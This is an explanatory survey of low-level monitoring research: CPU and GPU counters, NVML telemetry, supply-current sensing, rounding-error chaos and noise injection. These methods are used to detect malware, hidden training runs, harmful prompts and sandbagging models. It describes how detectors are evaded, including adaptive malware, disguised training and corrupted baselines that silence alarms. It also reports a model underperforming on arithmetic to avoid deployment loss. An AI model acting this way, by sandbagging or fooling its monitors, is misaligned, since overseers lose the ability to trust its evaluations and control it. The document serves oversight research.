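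Zhou and colleagues tested this by adding ransomware to Notepad++, a popular text editor. They had already trained six classifiers on both malicious and harmless programs. Five of them raised no correct flags. The sixth, AdaBoost, was right in 50.85% of its flags, about what guessing would achieve. The encryption changed the counts only slightly from the editor's normal activity, and a classifier must tolerate slight changes to work at all. Zhou and colleagues concluded that low-level processor events have no causal link to what makes software malicious, and that earlier researchers had mistaken correlation for causation.

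Botacin and Grégio, in *Why we need a theory of maliciousness*, trace the dispute to different ideas of what malware is. Most malware uses files, networks and system functions as ordinary software does, but for a bad purpose, and its effect on the hardware is incidental. Some attacks, however, work by causing unusual hardware behavior. Rowhammer, for example, accesses memory so intensively that neighboring bits change value. Botacin and Grégio argue that counters should detect attacks of this sort well and the rest poorly.

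The test used 1,000 Linux malware samples, 50 of which exploited hardware side effects, and 1,000 harmless programs. One classifier used the sequence of functions that a program called, a common approach in malware detection. The other used processor counters. On ordinary malware, the function-call classifier was 98% accurate and the counter classifier 85%. On the 50 side-effect samples, the function-call classifier detected 6% and the counter classifier 96%. Combining the two raised overall accuracy to 97.9%, from 93.4% for the function-call classifier alone.

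The contrast is striking, but it comes from 50 samples, so 96% means 48 of them. The overall scores exactly equal the average of the two malware groups' scores, weighted 95% and 5%, so they seem to leave out the harmless programs. The comparison gives no false positive rate.

In a second test, Botacin and Grégio expanded the 50 samples to 500 by making altered copies, then trained and tested on these and 500 ordinary samples. The counters still did better on the side-effect group, but their lead fell from 90 percentage points to 17. The conventional classifier may have done so badly in the first test partly because it had few such examples to learn from. The copies all came from the same 50 programs, so if copies of one program landed in both training and test data, this test has the same problem as a trace-level split.

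Botacin and Grégio accept most of the earlier criticism but reject the conclusion that counters cannot detect malware. A proof from the 1980s established that no perfect malware detector can exist. Antivirus companies kept using file signatures after attackers learned to get around them, so the one undetected ransomware program in Zhou's example does not settle whether counters are useful. The critics' datasets were also small. Intel has adopted a counter-based method in its security products to detect ransomware. Botacin and Grégio see noise as a reason to build more robust classifiers, and they recommend using counters alongside other detectors.

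Intel's decision to include counters is good evidence against the claim that they reveal nothing about malware. Zhou's own random forest also had an AUROC of 0.90 on programs it had not seen, far above guessing. Intel's decision is weaker evidence on ransomware, because the reason given with Zhou's example applies wherever the harm depends on ownership or consent. The decision shows that a company found counters worth including, but it doesn't show how well they work by themselves.

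The distinction between side effects and meaning also applies to language models. GPU telemetry might expose a model that runs a large unauthorized computation, but it has no obvious connection to whether a sentence is true. Activations, by contrast, contain at least the information that determines the model's answer, because the model computes the answer from them. A monitor still has to find the part of that information that distinguishes a lie from an honest answer.

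### Cache attacks that blend in

Attacks on the processor's cache should be the easiest for counters to detect, since they work entirely through hardware side effects. Demme's classifiers caught every one in the test data, but nobody had tried to hide those attacks. In their 2024 review *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge"), Kosasih, Feng and colleagues examined many later proposals for detecting such attacks and found four common shortcomings. Researchers often failed to consider what their accuracy would mean in practice, left out part of the slowdown that monitoring causes, and either did not report how quickly the detector responded or reported a slow response. They also assumed that an attacker would use a variant of a published demonstration and not try to disguise it.

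The code and data for the vast majority of proposals were unavailable, so the team built a detector of the same general type, which matched the published results on demonstration attacks. They then tested it on an attack hidden in an otherwise harmless program. The attack still worked, and the counter values showed no statistically significant change. In an earlier version of the study by Kosasih, which surveyed 48 papers, a detector that caught the demonstration attacks with perfect accuracy missed the disguised ones, as did two publicly available detectors.

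Kosasih and colleagues concluded that counter-based detection of cache attacks was not yet ready for real-world use. Their results narrow Botacin and Grégio's claim. An attack that depends on hardware side effects must leave some trace, but the trace may be too faint to distinguish from a normal program's activity. Good detection of undisguised attacks therefore gives little assurance that a detector will catch disguised ones.

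### Malware that adapts to the detector

In *RHMD* (2017), Khasawneh, Abu-Ghazaleh and colleagues measured what happens when malware authors adapt to a detector that uses low-level signals. They collected 3,000 malicious and 554 harmless Windows programs and recorded which instructions the programs executed, how they accessed memory, and events such as taken branches. The recordings came from instrumentation software in a virtual machine rather than real counters, so the results leave out most of the noise that Das and colleagues measured, and detection on real hardware could be worse.

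The team assumed that an attacker has access to a machine with a similar detector and can learn from its decisions. Malware adapted in this way escaped a simple linear detector in most cases while running only about 10% slower. A neural network was slightly harder to fool, but the malware still escaped it about 80% of the time. Random changes to the malware had no such effect, so an attacker needs information about the particular detector. Das and colleagues later found that an attacker could also defeat their detector for return-oriented programming, whatever its settings, by deliberately increasing the measurement noise.

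Defenders can respond by retraining the detector on adapted malware. This failed for the linear detector, which caught the adapted malware only by missing more of the unadapted malware. The retrained neural network caught the adapted malware and remained accurate on everything else, but a new round of adaptation defeated it again. After seven rounds, retraining no longer worked, and the network could not separate malware from harmless programs.

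*HMD-Hardener* reports a similar recovery on processor counters. Adapted malware cut a detector's accuracy from 82% to 18.1%, and training the detector on such malware raised it back to 81.2%. That result is encouraging for the kinds of attack the defender has already seen, but the repeated rounds in the earlier experiment suggest that the recovery may not last once attackers adapt to the retrained detector.

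Khasawneh and colleagues therefore proposed a randomized defense. Instead of using one detector, the defender keeps several that look at different signals or use different time windows, and switches among them unpredictably. An attacker who studies the decisions sees a mixture of rules and cannot reproduce it exactly with a single rule. The team adapted a theorem from learning theory that sets a minimum for the attacker's error:

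*attacker's error ≥ the smallest value, over all detectors i, of Σ pⱼ × Dᵢⱼ*

Here *pⱼ* is the probability that the defender uses detector *j*, *Dᵢⱼ* is the share of cases on which detectors *i* and *j* disagree, and the sum runs over all detectors other than *i*. The limit applies to an attacker who imitates the defender using the same types of classifiers.

Suppose a defender picks at random between two detectors, using each half the time. One is wrong on 10% of cases and the other on 20%, and they never make the same mistake, so they disagree on 30% of cases. An attacker who copies either one perfectly will mispredict the defender's decision on half of those, or 15% of all cases. But the defender is also wrong on 15% of cases, compared with 10% using the better detector alone. If both detectors were perfect, they would never disagree, and randomizing would give no protection.

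In the team's experiments with six detectors, the attacker's error was about 25%. Adapted malware could no longer hide reliably, and protection grew with the number and variety of detectors. Adding three detectors to an open-source processor design increased its area by only 1.72% and its power use by only 0.78%. The larger drawback is lower accuracy on ordinary malware, because a random mixture performs only as well as the average of its members. Khasawneh and colleagues reduce this loss by combining decisions from several successive time windows.

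Later researchers have tried to make randomized detection more effective. Abolhasani Zeraatkar and colleagues describe a follow-up that uses game theory to calculate how often to use each detector. It caught more than 45% of the ordinary malware and more than 30% of the adapted malware that the original version had missed. Islam, Alouani and Khasawneh instead keep a single detector and add random noise to its internal computations.

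Khasawneh and colleagues acknowledge limits to randomization. An attacker who knows exactly which detectors are in the pool can still evade all of them, though doing so slows the malware more. They also assume that the attacker needs the malware to run reasonably fast, because they consider detection impossible for any anomaly detector, with or without hardware signals, if the attacker can accept any slowdown.

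## Experiments that read a model's behavior from GPU activity

Language models run mostly on GPUs, which have their own counters and sensors. In 2025 and 2026, several teams tested what these reveal about what a GPU is doing. They looked for harmful user requests, training runs that someone wanted to hide, false claims about a model's size, and attacks on GPU programs. None of them tried to detect misaligned behavior, but the results are still relevant because they show which kinds of activity change a GPU's readings and what resources it takes to collect them.

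### Harmful prompts and expert routing

Lv and colleagues came closest to monitoring what people use a model for, with a method called RouteScan for mixture-of-experts models. The prompt affects how much work each expert does, which changes how many threads the GPU launches for that expert. RouteScan scores each request using only these thread counts.

The measurement takes place in the prefill phase. In each layer, the load of an expert is the number of prompt tokens that the router sends to it:

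*ℓᵢ = Σₜ 1[i ∈ Sₜ]*

Here *Sₜ* is the set of experts the router picks for token *t*. Each term in the sum is 1 if expert *i* is in that set and 0 otherwise.

A GPU doesn't record token counts, so thread counts serve as a proxy for the loads. Lv and colleagues tested this proxy on one model, OLMoE, and one type of GPU. The relationship between token count and thread count was linear across 4,923 launches of expert programs, but those launches covered only 23 distinct combinations of the two.

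Long prompts raise the load on every expert, so the method divides each load by the layer's total:

*pᵢ = ℓᵢ / Σⱼ ℓⱼ*

It also measures how widely the work is spread, using the effective number of experts:

*effective experts = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ)*

With an even load, this equals the number of experts that received any tokens. It falls as the load concentrates on fewer of them.

Suppose a layer has eight experts, the router picks two for each token, and a prompt has ten tokens, which makes 20 assignments. If four experts receive 8, 6, 4 and 2 tokens, their shares are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the effective number of experts is about 3.6. If another prompt sends 10, 8, 1 and 1 tokens to the same four experts, the effective number is about 2.8. Both prompts use half the experts in the layer, but the second sends 18 of its 20 assignments to just two of them.

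RouteScan keeps every expert's share, plus four summary numbers for each layer. For gpt-oss-20b, which has 24 layers of 32 experts, that comes to 864 numbers per request. A selection step drops the least useful numbers and gives more weight to those that consistently separated harmful from harmless prompts across sources of training data. Logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, then produces a score, which a calibration step converts to a scale from 0 to 1. The monitor flags requests that score above 0.5.

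The team tested four open models (gpt-oss-20b, OLMoE, one from DeepSeek and one from Qwen) on two types of NVIDIA GPU. The harmful prompts came from published benchmarks, and the team made a harmless version of each by replacing only the harmful keywords. They held out one benchmark at a time, trained and calibrated the classifier on the others, and tested it on the held-out one. The table gives the lowest and highest results across the eight combinations of model and GPU.

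| Held-out benchmark | AUROC | Accuracy at the fixed threshold |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 0.964–0.999 | 92.5–98.5% |
| HarmBench | 0.981–0.993 | 88.8–94.5% |
| StrongREJECT | 0.967–0.986 | 89.8–95.5% |
| CatHarmfulQA | 0.919–0.982 | 84.5–92.5% |

The classifier ranked prompts well even on unfamiliar benchmarks, but its fixed threshold separated harmful from harmless prompts less accurately. On HarmBench, the classifier for the DeepSeek model had an AUROC of 0.987 on one GPU type but an accuracy of only 88.8%. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, the accuracy and F1 score together imply that the monitor caught nearly every harmful prompt but also flagged about 22% of the harmless ones. At that rate, 10 million harmless exchanges would produce more than two million false alarms. An operator could raise the threshold, but would need labeled examples from the new traffic to know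 how far.

The harmful and harmless prompts in each matched pair have nearly the same length and sentence structure, so neither can explain the result. This is a good feature of the design, because a classifier can score well by recognizing style when harmful and harmless prompts come from different collections. In a preliminary test, a mapping method that ignored the labels placed the two prompts in a pair close together, while a method that used the labels separated them with an F1 score of 0.892.

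But the prompts in each pair differ in exactly the words that make one of them harmful, so the classifier may have learned to detect those words. Nuriyev and Kulp's reconstruction of text from token-by-token routing makes this plausible, since it showed that routing depends heavily on the tokens. RouteScan could then be a keyword filter that operates through the hardware. It would still protect privacy better than a filter that reads the text, but it might flag a historian's question about poison gas and miss a dangerous request phrased in harmless-sounding words. To test whether the classifier detects more than keywords, researchers would need harmless prompts that contain alarming words. They would also need ordinary traffic to measure the everyday false positive rate, because few real users send harmless copies of benchmark attacks.

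Lv and colleagues also tested jailbreaks, which are harmful requests reworded to get around a model's safety training. They trained the classifier with one rewording method and tested it on two others, using the Qwen and DeepSeek models. The AUROC was between 0.954 and 1.000. Because the harmless prompts in the test kept their original wording, the classifier could have scored well by detecting rewording rather than harm, which weakens the apparent evidence against the keyword explanation.

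A smaller study found much less difference in routing. *Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts* (Siddiky, 2026) compared ten harmless and ten harmful prompts in Mixtral 8x7B, which has 256 experts, eight in each of 32 layers. The 176 busiest experts accounted for 80% of the routing on the harmless prompts, compared with the 174 busiest on the harmful ones. Siddiky calls the separation between the two sets modest.

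The two findings are compatible. Averages over ten prompts can hide small, consistent differences that a classifier trained on many labeled prompts can combine. Mixtral's router also chooses among fewer experts, so each choice carries less information. Still, the Mixtral result suggests that harmful prompts do not activate an obviously distinct set of experts. A monitor without labeled examples of harm, such as an anomaly detector, might have trouble detecting them.

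RouteScan detects misuse from measurements taken before the model generates its first token, so it cannot detect anything the model does while answering. A comparable test for misaligned behavior, which Lv and colleagues did not run, would measure routing during the answer and compare honest with deceptive answers to the same prompts.

### Hidden training runs

Some proposed international agreements would restrict large training runs but allow inference, so inspectors would have to tell the two apart. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested whether basic GPU telemetry is enough to do this. Once a second, they read nine values through NVIDIA's management library, NVML: power draw, temperature, memory in use, processor and memory utilization, two clock speeds, and the data traffic in each direction between the GPU and the rest of the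 computer.

The team recorded 1,404 runs on nine types of GPU, from a laptop chip to NVIDIA's B200, totaling about 117 GPU-hours. Of these, 867 were training and 352 were inference. The other 185 included scientific computing, video rendering, cryptocurrency mining and idle periods. For each 30-second window, the team calculated 166 features, such as averages, variability and repeating patterns. A random forest used these features to classify the window as training or something else.

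The classifier was right on 98.2% of windows, catching 98.9% of the training windows with a false positive rate of 3.06%. The team kept all windows from the same run together when splitting the data. In a stricter test without disguised workloads, they held out every run of a workload and still got an average accuracy of 97.6%. These results are far better than those Zhou and colleagues got for malware with a similar type of classifier.

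The physical difference between training and inference probably explains much of the gap. Inference only runs the model's layers forward. Training also runs a backward pass, which calculates how to adjust each weight and takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training uses about three times as much energy per token. An operator can spread this energy use over a longer period but cannot avoid it. Training is itself a heavy use of the hardware, as is an attack on the processor's cache.

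However, a simple rule based on the ratio of calculations to memory traffic would not have been enough to identify training. Rahman and Tajdari examined 286 configurations of non-training work on one type of GPU, and in about 35% of them this ratio was within the range for training. The classifier had to use both the levels of the readings and how they changed over time.

The classifier could transfer poorly when it was trained on only one type of GPU. After training on a consumer GPU, its accuracy on data-center GPUs often fell below 50%, no better than guessing. Accuracy was consistently above 90% when it was trained on one data-center GPU and tested on another. When it was trained on eight types and tested on the ninth, accuracy was at least 99.4%. A regulator could therefore probably apply one classifier to new hardware if it had been trained on a wide range of GPUs. However, many of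 the workloads ran on several types of GPU, so this test measured transfer to new hardware more than transfer to new workloads.

The team also disguised training as other activity, using 20 families of techniques over five rounds, and retrained the classifier on the new disguises after each round. New disguises often got past the existing classifier, but the retrained one caught every disguise it had learned from. The team left out one family at a time to estimate how well the classifier would detect an unseen disguise. Average detection was 92.2% across all 20 families, and at least 99.6% for training spread over several GPUs. Detection was weakest when the evader had studied the classifier's internal workings. The average for the hardest family was 43%.

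This result is more encouraging than Khasawneh's experiment with malware, in which retraining stopped working after seven rounds. Training uses energy, which gives the defender a signal that is difficult to remove. But the result covers only five rounds, and the same team designed both the disguises and the defense. The team also did not test an evader who writes custom low-level GPU code.

The false positive rate may be a bigger obstacle in practice. At a rate of 3.06%, the classifier would wrongly flag about 300 of 10,000 GPUs running inference in any given window. A real training run lasts days or weeks, so an inspector could wait for many flags in a row. Waiting would remove random errors, but not errors from legitimate work that consistently resembles training. The recordings did not include inference for many users at once, which is the normal workload for a company serving a language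 model, so the false positive rate for that work is unknown.

In this scenario, whoever hides the training run has the bad intent. A misaligned model with access to GPUs could in principle start its own training run, and the readings would presumably look much the same. The operator could not tell from them who had ordered the run, but a flag on a GPU with no scheduled training would at least be a reason to investigate.

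### Readings that the operator cannot forge

NVML readings are useful to an inspector only if the operator reports them honestly. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) points out that someone with full control of the host computer can reset, forge or suppress a GPU's counters. Even NVIDIA's H100, a high-end data-center GPU, has no built-in log that the operator cannot alter. Rahman and Tajdari accept this limit, and their results assume protected hardware that signs the readings and prevents anyone from replacing the monitoring software.

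Monfared and colleagues propose testing a GPU from outside. A verifier sends it a calculation with a random element and times the answer, which should take longer if the GPU is busy with other work. The test does not depend on the GPU's own counters, but it gives the GPU extra work, and the team acknowledges that one version uses considerable power. This makes it less attractive as a low-overhead monitor than readings the hardware already produces.

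An external sensor avoids both problems but requires physical access. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe to the power supply of one NVIDIA H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of current at about 200,000 readings a second. The operator declares what the GPU will do, which in this experiment was processing prompts, generating tokens or idling. The verifier then fits an anomaly detector to recordings of that declared work, without any examples of model training.

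The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, including training that Kimpson had disguised in five ways. Its false positive rate was 0.6% while the GPU generated tokens and 0.1% while the GPU was idle. To reduce false alarms, Kimpson had the monitor raise an alarm only after flagging three of five consecutive windows. The monitor caught all 188 hidden training episodes on the test day, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

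One false alarm per 8.8 hours on each GPU would mean about 27,000 a day in a data center with 10,000 GPUs, though a rate based on a single alarm is very uncertain. The experiment used only one GPU and a model with 168 million parameters, and nobody tuned the disguises to evade the detector.

The weak point is the recording of normal work. When Kimpson first left idle periods out of it entirely, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the GPU was idle, which an operator would notice immediately. In another test, Kimpson defined normal work from token generation alone but set the alarm threshold on recordings that also included idle periods. The idle periods pushed the threshold so high that the monitor missed all 188 episodes. It also raised no alarms on declared work, so nothing indicated a problem. An operator can produce the same lack of alarms by deliberately corrupting the recordings.

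A verifier can expose some of these failures by running a known example of training. The working detector flagged every window of that training, while the silent one flagged 0.17% of them. Researchers would need a reliable example of misaligned behavior to run a comparable check for it.

### Attacks on GPU programs

A GPU runs a neural network as a sequence of small programs, many of which multiply matrices. An attacker who exploits a memory flaw may be able to alter these programs or make the GPU skip them. *ShadowScope* (Almusaddar, Williams and colleagues, 2025) tried to detect such changes by comparing the GPU's performance counters with those recorded when the same programs ran on a clean machine.

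The main difficulty is matching the counter readings to individual programs, because a GPU runs many programs in quick succession and their timing varies. The team inserted a short, distinctive operation before and after each program, which left a recognizable mark in the readings and let the monitor compare one program at a time. The monitor raised an alarm after four consecutive mismatches, so that an isolated disturbance would not trigger it.

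The tests covered four kinds of attack, with 100 clean and 100 attacked recordings for each test program. The monitor caught an average of 96% of attacks that redirected a program and 95% of attacks that skipped part of a neural network, with false positive rates of 9% and 2%. It caught nearly all attacks that disturbed the GPU's memory or slowed other programs down, with a false positive rate of 4% for each. Results were worst for very short programs. One sorting program had a false positive rate of 25% because it finished before the counters had taken 20 readings.

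Other workloads on the same GPU also changed the readings. On a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match, clean runs of one neural network averaged 0.98 when it ran alone. The average fell to 0.95 when the network ran alongside copies of itself and to 0.90 when it ran alongside a different program. The team expects the larger drop to cause more false alarms. Like the noise in ordinary processor counters, this interference would be hard to avoid on a busy server.

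An attack that skips a layer is easy to recognize because one of the expected programs is missing. But a model runs the same layers whether its answer is deceptive or honest, so a misaligned model may well pass ShadowScope's check.

In *Enhancing Edge AI System Security with a Stacked Hardware Security Controller*, Benda, Kurshan and Franzon (2026) studied a wider range of activity with simpler readings. They collected NVML data ten times a second on one type of GPU under six workloads. Two simulated training and inference, three simulated malicious programs, and one left the GPU idle. The simulated training drew 349 watts, while an attack that flips bits in memory drew 237 watts at about the same reported utilization. The team could separate all six workloads on a chart by combining several readings. However, they had only about five minutes of data for each workload and reported no error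 rates.

One of the malicious programs copied large blocks of data out of the GPU to imitate the theft of a model's weights. A model smuggling out its own weights is one of the few kinds of misaligned behavior that could plausibly show up in basic telemetry, but the recordings suggest that the signal would be faint. The simulated theft sent out 603 kilobytes a second, close to the 627 sent out by ordinary inference. The theft stood out because it combined this traffic with a power draw of only 34 watts, less than the 45 watts of an idle GPU. A GPU that was also answering requests would draw far more power, so this combination would not appear.

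Benda and colleagues acknowledge that hardware monitoring may miss quiet threats such as data theft and backdoors. They also show that shared use can easily distort the readings. In earlier recordings on a shared cluster, a supposedly idle GPU showed 99% utilization because other people's jobs were running on it.

### The cost of more detailed readings

Rahman and Tajdari describe NVML telemetry as having zero overhead: reading the nine values once a second does not measurably slow the GPU, so data centers can leave it on all the time. Operators can use it to tell that a GPU is training a model, but it is probably too coarse to follow a single answer. Tools that record individual GPU programs provide far more detail but add far more overhead.

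*Wave* (Xu, Gong et al., 2026) used such a tool to check whether a company is running a model of the size it claims. A customer who pays for a large model cannot easily tell whether the provider has substituted a smaller one. The amount of computation in a model's matrix multiplications depends on the width and number of its layers, so detailed counters can put limits on its size. The project's code page, sept-usc's *Wave*, includes tests on three types of NVIDIA GPU. In one test, the claimed minimum size is 25% above the model's actual size, and the method should report that the readings do not support the claim.

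The counters come from Nsight Compute, NVIDIA's tool for examining GPU programs. Rahman and Tajdari put the added running time at 1,200% to 5,300%, so a calculation that normally takes one minute would take 13 to 54 minutes. Running a second language model as a monitor might double the computation needed for inference, which would be a much smaller overhead.

Overhead depends on the level of detail recorded as well as the tool. *WarpGuard* (2026), a system that checks the path a program takes through its code, can record either every short block of GPU instructions or only whole functions. On one benchmark, recording only whole functions cut the overhead from 9.3 times to 1.3 times, which is still high for a monitor that has to watch all traffic.

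Special hardware could reduce the slowdown from monitoring. Almusaddar and colleagues designed a version of ShadowScope with its own circuits inside the GPU. In a simulation of an older NVIDIA design, this version added about 0.03% to the chip's area and slowed programs by an average of 4.6%, though one of the two neural networks they tried slowed by 9.2%. The team reports a noticeable slowdown for the version that runs on existing GPUs but gives no figure.

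Lv and colleagues don't report how long RouteScan takes to gather the thread counts or how much this slows the model. Without those figures, we can't tell whether RouteScan is a low-overhead monitor. Its classifier takes little compute, since it only adds up several hundred weighted numbers per request. Most of the overhead may come from obtaining a separate thread count for each expert and each request, which the always-on readings do not provide.

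A provider could avoid this expense by using its own serving software to count the tokens sent to each expert. The regulator would then have to trust that software, but RouteScan already assumes that the provider cooperates with the audit and reports its data truthfully, so it is unclear what the GPU measurements add. They would matter more if someone could collect them without the provider's help, which Lv and colleagues did not test.

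An operator can also limit the overhead by running a slow profiler only occasionally. Profiling one request in 10,000 would add only about 0.5% to total computing time, even at an overhead of 5,300% per profiled request, assuming requests of similar length. Occasional checks suit the model substitution that Xu and colleagues try to detect, because a provider that has swapped in a smaller model for everyone will fail any check. They are much less useful for misaligned behavior that appears in a few answers out of millions, because the profiler would almost never be running when it occurred.

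## Experiments with rounding error and injected noise

GPU readings show how hard the hardware is working. Rounding error arises in the model's own calculations, so it could in principle carry more information about what the model is doing. Researchers have measured how rounding errors spread through a model and used numerical traces to check which model a company is running. They have also added noise to models to expose those that hide their abilities. Of these methods, only adding noise has been used to test for misaligned behavior, and it works as an audit before deployment, not as a runtime monitor.

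### Why identical runs give different numbers

A GPU adds up thousands of products to compute one number in an activation. Because of rounding, the result depends slightly on the order of addition, which varies with the batch size, hardware and software. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines quoted by the software developer Willison, identifies changing server load, which changes the batch size, as the main cause of variation. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) points out that in mixture-of-experts models, the other requests in a batch can also affect which experts process a token.

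These differences can change the text. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters gave 80 different answers when run 1,000 times on the same prompt, even though it always chose the most probable token. Engineers can remove much of this variation on fixed hardware by using GPU programs that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. The variation remains when a company uses several types of GPU or several versions of the serving software.

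### Three responses to a tiny disturbance

Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, measured how a tiny change to the input spreads through Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-20b. They moved the vectors that enter the first layer a small distance *ε* in a chosen direction *v*. They then looked at the last vector the model computes before it turns to token probabilities, and divided the change in that vector by the change in the input:

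*D(ε, v) = ‖f(x + εv) − f(x)‖ / ε*

Here *x* is the original input and *f(x)* is the final vector. If *D* is 100, the model has magnified the disturbance a hundredfold. For a smooth mathematical function, *D* would approach a fixed value as *ε* shrinks. *D* did not do this in the two models, and the team distinguishes three regimes.

In the constant regime, the disturbance is so small that rounding erases it, and the output stays bit-for-bit identical. In the chaotic regime, the disturbance is slightly larger and part of it survives. Rounding errors then amplify it from the early layers onward, and the size of the final change hardly depends on the disturbance's direction. In the signal-dominated regime, the disturbance is large enough to outweigh the rounding errors, and some directions affect the output much more than others, as calculus predicts.

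In one Llama test with 32-bit numbers, the constant regime ended at a distance of about 10⁻¹⁰ in all 4,096 directions the team tried. Using 16-bit or 64-bit numbers moved the boundaries between regimes but did not remove them.

Chaos affects the text mainly when the top two tokens are almost tied. The team created such a near tie after the words "The capital of France is" and recorded which token ranked first at each point on a grid of tiny disturbances. The top token differed between neighboring points about 16% of the time. A monitor could use output confidence to find near ties with far less computation.

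The same study offers a rough test of whether harmful requests are numerically unusual by comparing prompts from AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, with general-knowledge questions from TruthfulQA. In Llama, average instability was about 3.8 million on the harmful prompts and 8.8 million on the general-knowledge questions. In gpt-oss-20b, it was higher on the harmful prompts, at about 680,000 compared with 260,000. The median was zero in all four cases, so the averages reflect rare, very large jumps, and the gpt-oss-20b figures rest on only ten prompts per set. These results are not evidence that harmful requests have a numerical signature, and the team leaves any connection with adversarial attacks to future work.

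Measuring sensitivity reliably also takes a lot of computation. In one example, rounding errors inflated a single estimate to above 900, although the theoretical maximum was about 615. Averaging over 100 noisy samples brought the estimate down to about 600. Each sample requires running the model on both the original and the disturbed input, so the average took 200 passes. Islam and colleagues consider this extra computation negligible, which may be true for research but not for a monitor that has to score every request.

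Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Hidden Reliability Risks in Large Language Models* that changing only the numerical precision can turn a model's refusal into a harmful answer. But none of these studies links ordinary rounding sensitivity to misaligned behavior. To look for a link, researchers would have to compare a model's sensitivity when it is honest with its sensitivity when it deceives, cheats or deliberately underperforms.

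### Noise that exposes hidden ability

Deliberate underperformance, often called sandbagging, matters because developers and governments use tests to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release. In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) tried to detect it by adding random noise to a model's weights. A model performing at full ability should score lower as the noise increases. A sandbagging model's score may instead rise, because the noise can disrupt whatever causes the underperformance before it destroys the underlying ability.

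Each trial covered about 100 noise levels, from zero to the point where the model became incoherent. The team ran the benchmark at every level and calculated an improvement ratio:

*improvement ratio = best score with noise / score without noise*

A model that scores 30% without noise and reaches 60% at some noise level has a ratio of 2. A full test ran five trials, each with different random noise, and used the highest ratio. Choosing the best of so many scores makes almost any model appear to improve a little. Models trying their best had average ratios between 1.00 and 1.14.

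In most of the experiments, the team told the models to answer badly. The ratio was higher for the underperforming version in every combination of model and benchmark, though sometimes only slightly. For Llama 3 8B on questions about hazardous knowledge, it was 1.18, compared with 1.07 for the honest version. For Phi-3-medium on grade-school science questions, it was 10.3, which is possible only because the model initially answered less than 10% of them correctly.

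The team also calculated how often a single trial would have been enough. It counted a trial as a success if the ratio exceeded every ratio from the honest version of the same model on the same benchmark. Overall, 82% of trials succeeded, ranging from 61% for Llama 3 8B to 100% for a version of Mistral 7B trained to underperform. Among the benchmarks, the success rate was lowest on GSM8K, a set of multi-step math word problems, at 58%.

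A real auditor would not have an honest version of the model for comparison, so the team trained a classifier on the improvement ratios and tested it on models left out of the training data. The classifier was right about 96% of the time with five trials and 85% with one. This is good evidence that a threshold can carry over from one model to another, at least when the models have been told to fail.

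In the most realistic experiment, Mistral Large was instructed to do its best and was never told to underperform. But its input also included a developer's note that the company would not deploy it, and would erase its knowledge of arithmetic, if it scored above 5% on arithmetic questions. It solved 20 of 30 math problems, while two copies with injected noise solved all 30.

This case comes closest to misaligned behavior, but it is a single measurement on 30 problems, and the underperformance disappeared when the researchers removed a short phrase about monitoring from the instructions. The model's reasoning also openly included a motive. One trace contained the words "providing the correct answer might jeopardize my deployment." A monitor that read the trace could have caught this without injected noise.

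### A harder test

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) ran a contest at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. A red team prepared five models. It had trained two of them, Cedar and Oak, to underperform on certain tasks unless the prompt contained a password, and had tried to make them hard to detect. A blue team had to work out which models were sandbagging. It classified one of the five correctly in the first phase and two in the second, when it could also train the models.

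The blue team did not use noise injection during the contest. Researchers tried it on Cedar and Oak afterward, when they already knew the answers. They first confirmed that it worked on models that had simply been told to underperform, where the improvement ratio was typically about 2. On Cedar and Oak, the average ratio was 1.094 on tasks where the models were sandbagging and 1.038 on tasks where they performed well. If a model starts at 50%, those ratios correspond to best scores of 54.7% and 51.9%. The difference between the averages was statistically significant, but individual results overlapped too much for a single ratio to be very informative.

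The ratio dropped from 2 partly because Cedar had little accuracy to recover. It scored 75% on the reasoning benchmark BIG-Bench Hard while sandbagging and 90% with the password, so even a full recovery would give a ratio of only 1.2. The ratio is largest when a model fails badly, but a model hiding its sandbagging would probably underperform only slightly.

A more serious problem is that noise often improved Cedar and Oak even after the researchers had unlocked them with the password. Any model may score below its potential by accident, for example because training on one task made it worse at another. Taylor and colleagues compared each improvement ratio with how far the model had fallen below the original model it was made from. The two were strongly correlated (0.74), and the trend was similar whether or not the model was sandbagging. Noise injection can therefore indicate that a model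 could do better on a task, but not whether it is underperforming deliberately.

Tice and colleagues had found more encouraging results in two models that also needed a password. Their ratios were 3.1 and 5.0 without it, and noise produced almost no improvement with it. The results may differ because the red team was trying to defeat detection, or because the benchmarks and models were different. Cedar and Oak both came from Llama 3.3 70B, so we can't tell from the contest which explanation is right. Still, the later test is the better guide to a model that hides its abilities well. The method gave no clear separation there, even though the researchers knew the answers.

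Training on a single correct example of a task restored the hidden performance more reliably, bringing Cedar and Oak back to full performance on that task. This training sometimes improved the honest models too, so it was better at removing sandbagging than at proving that sandbagging had occurred.

### Why noise injection is an audit

Noise injection takes a lot of computation, so it would not be a lightweight runtime monitor even if it were more accurate. A full test runs a benchmark about 500 times, in five trials of about 100 runs each. Tice and colleagues report about 500 minutes on an NVIDIA A100 GPU for each combination of model and multiple-choice benchmark, including repeats and the honest version. The math problems took about five times as long. Taylor and colleagues warn that so many repetitions require a lot of computation for agents that work through long tasks.

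The method also needs questions with known answers, because it works by comparing scores, and live requests usually don't come with known answers. A company couldn't use the noisy copies to serve customers either, because most of them are worse than the original. Noise injection is better suited to testing before deployment, when a developer is already running benchmarks and can repeat them.

A further obstacle for outside auditors is that they need access to the weights, as *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) mentions in a short survey of detection methods. However, a developer could let them add noise to a model and run tests without showing them the weights.

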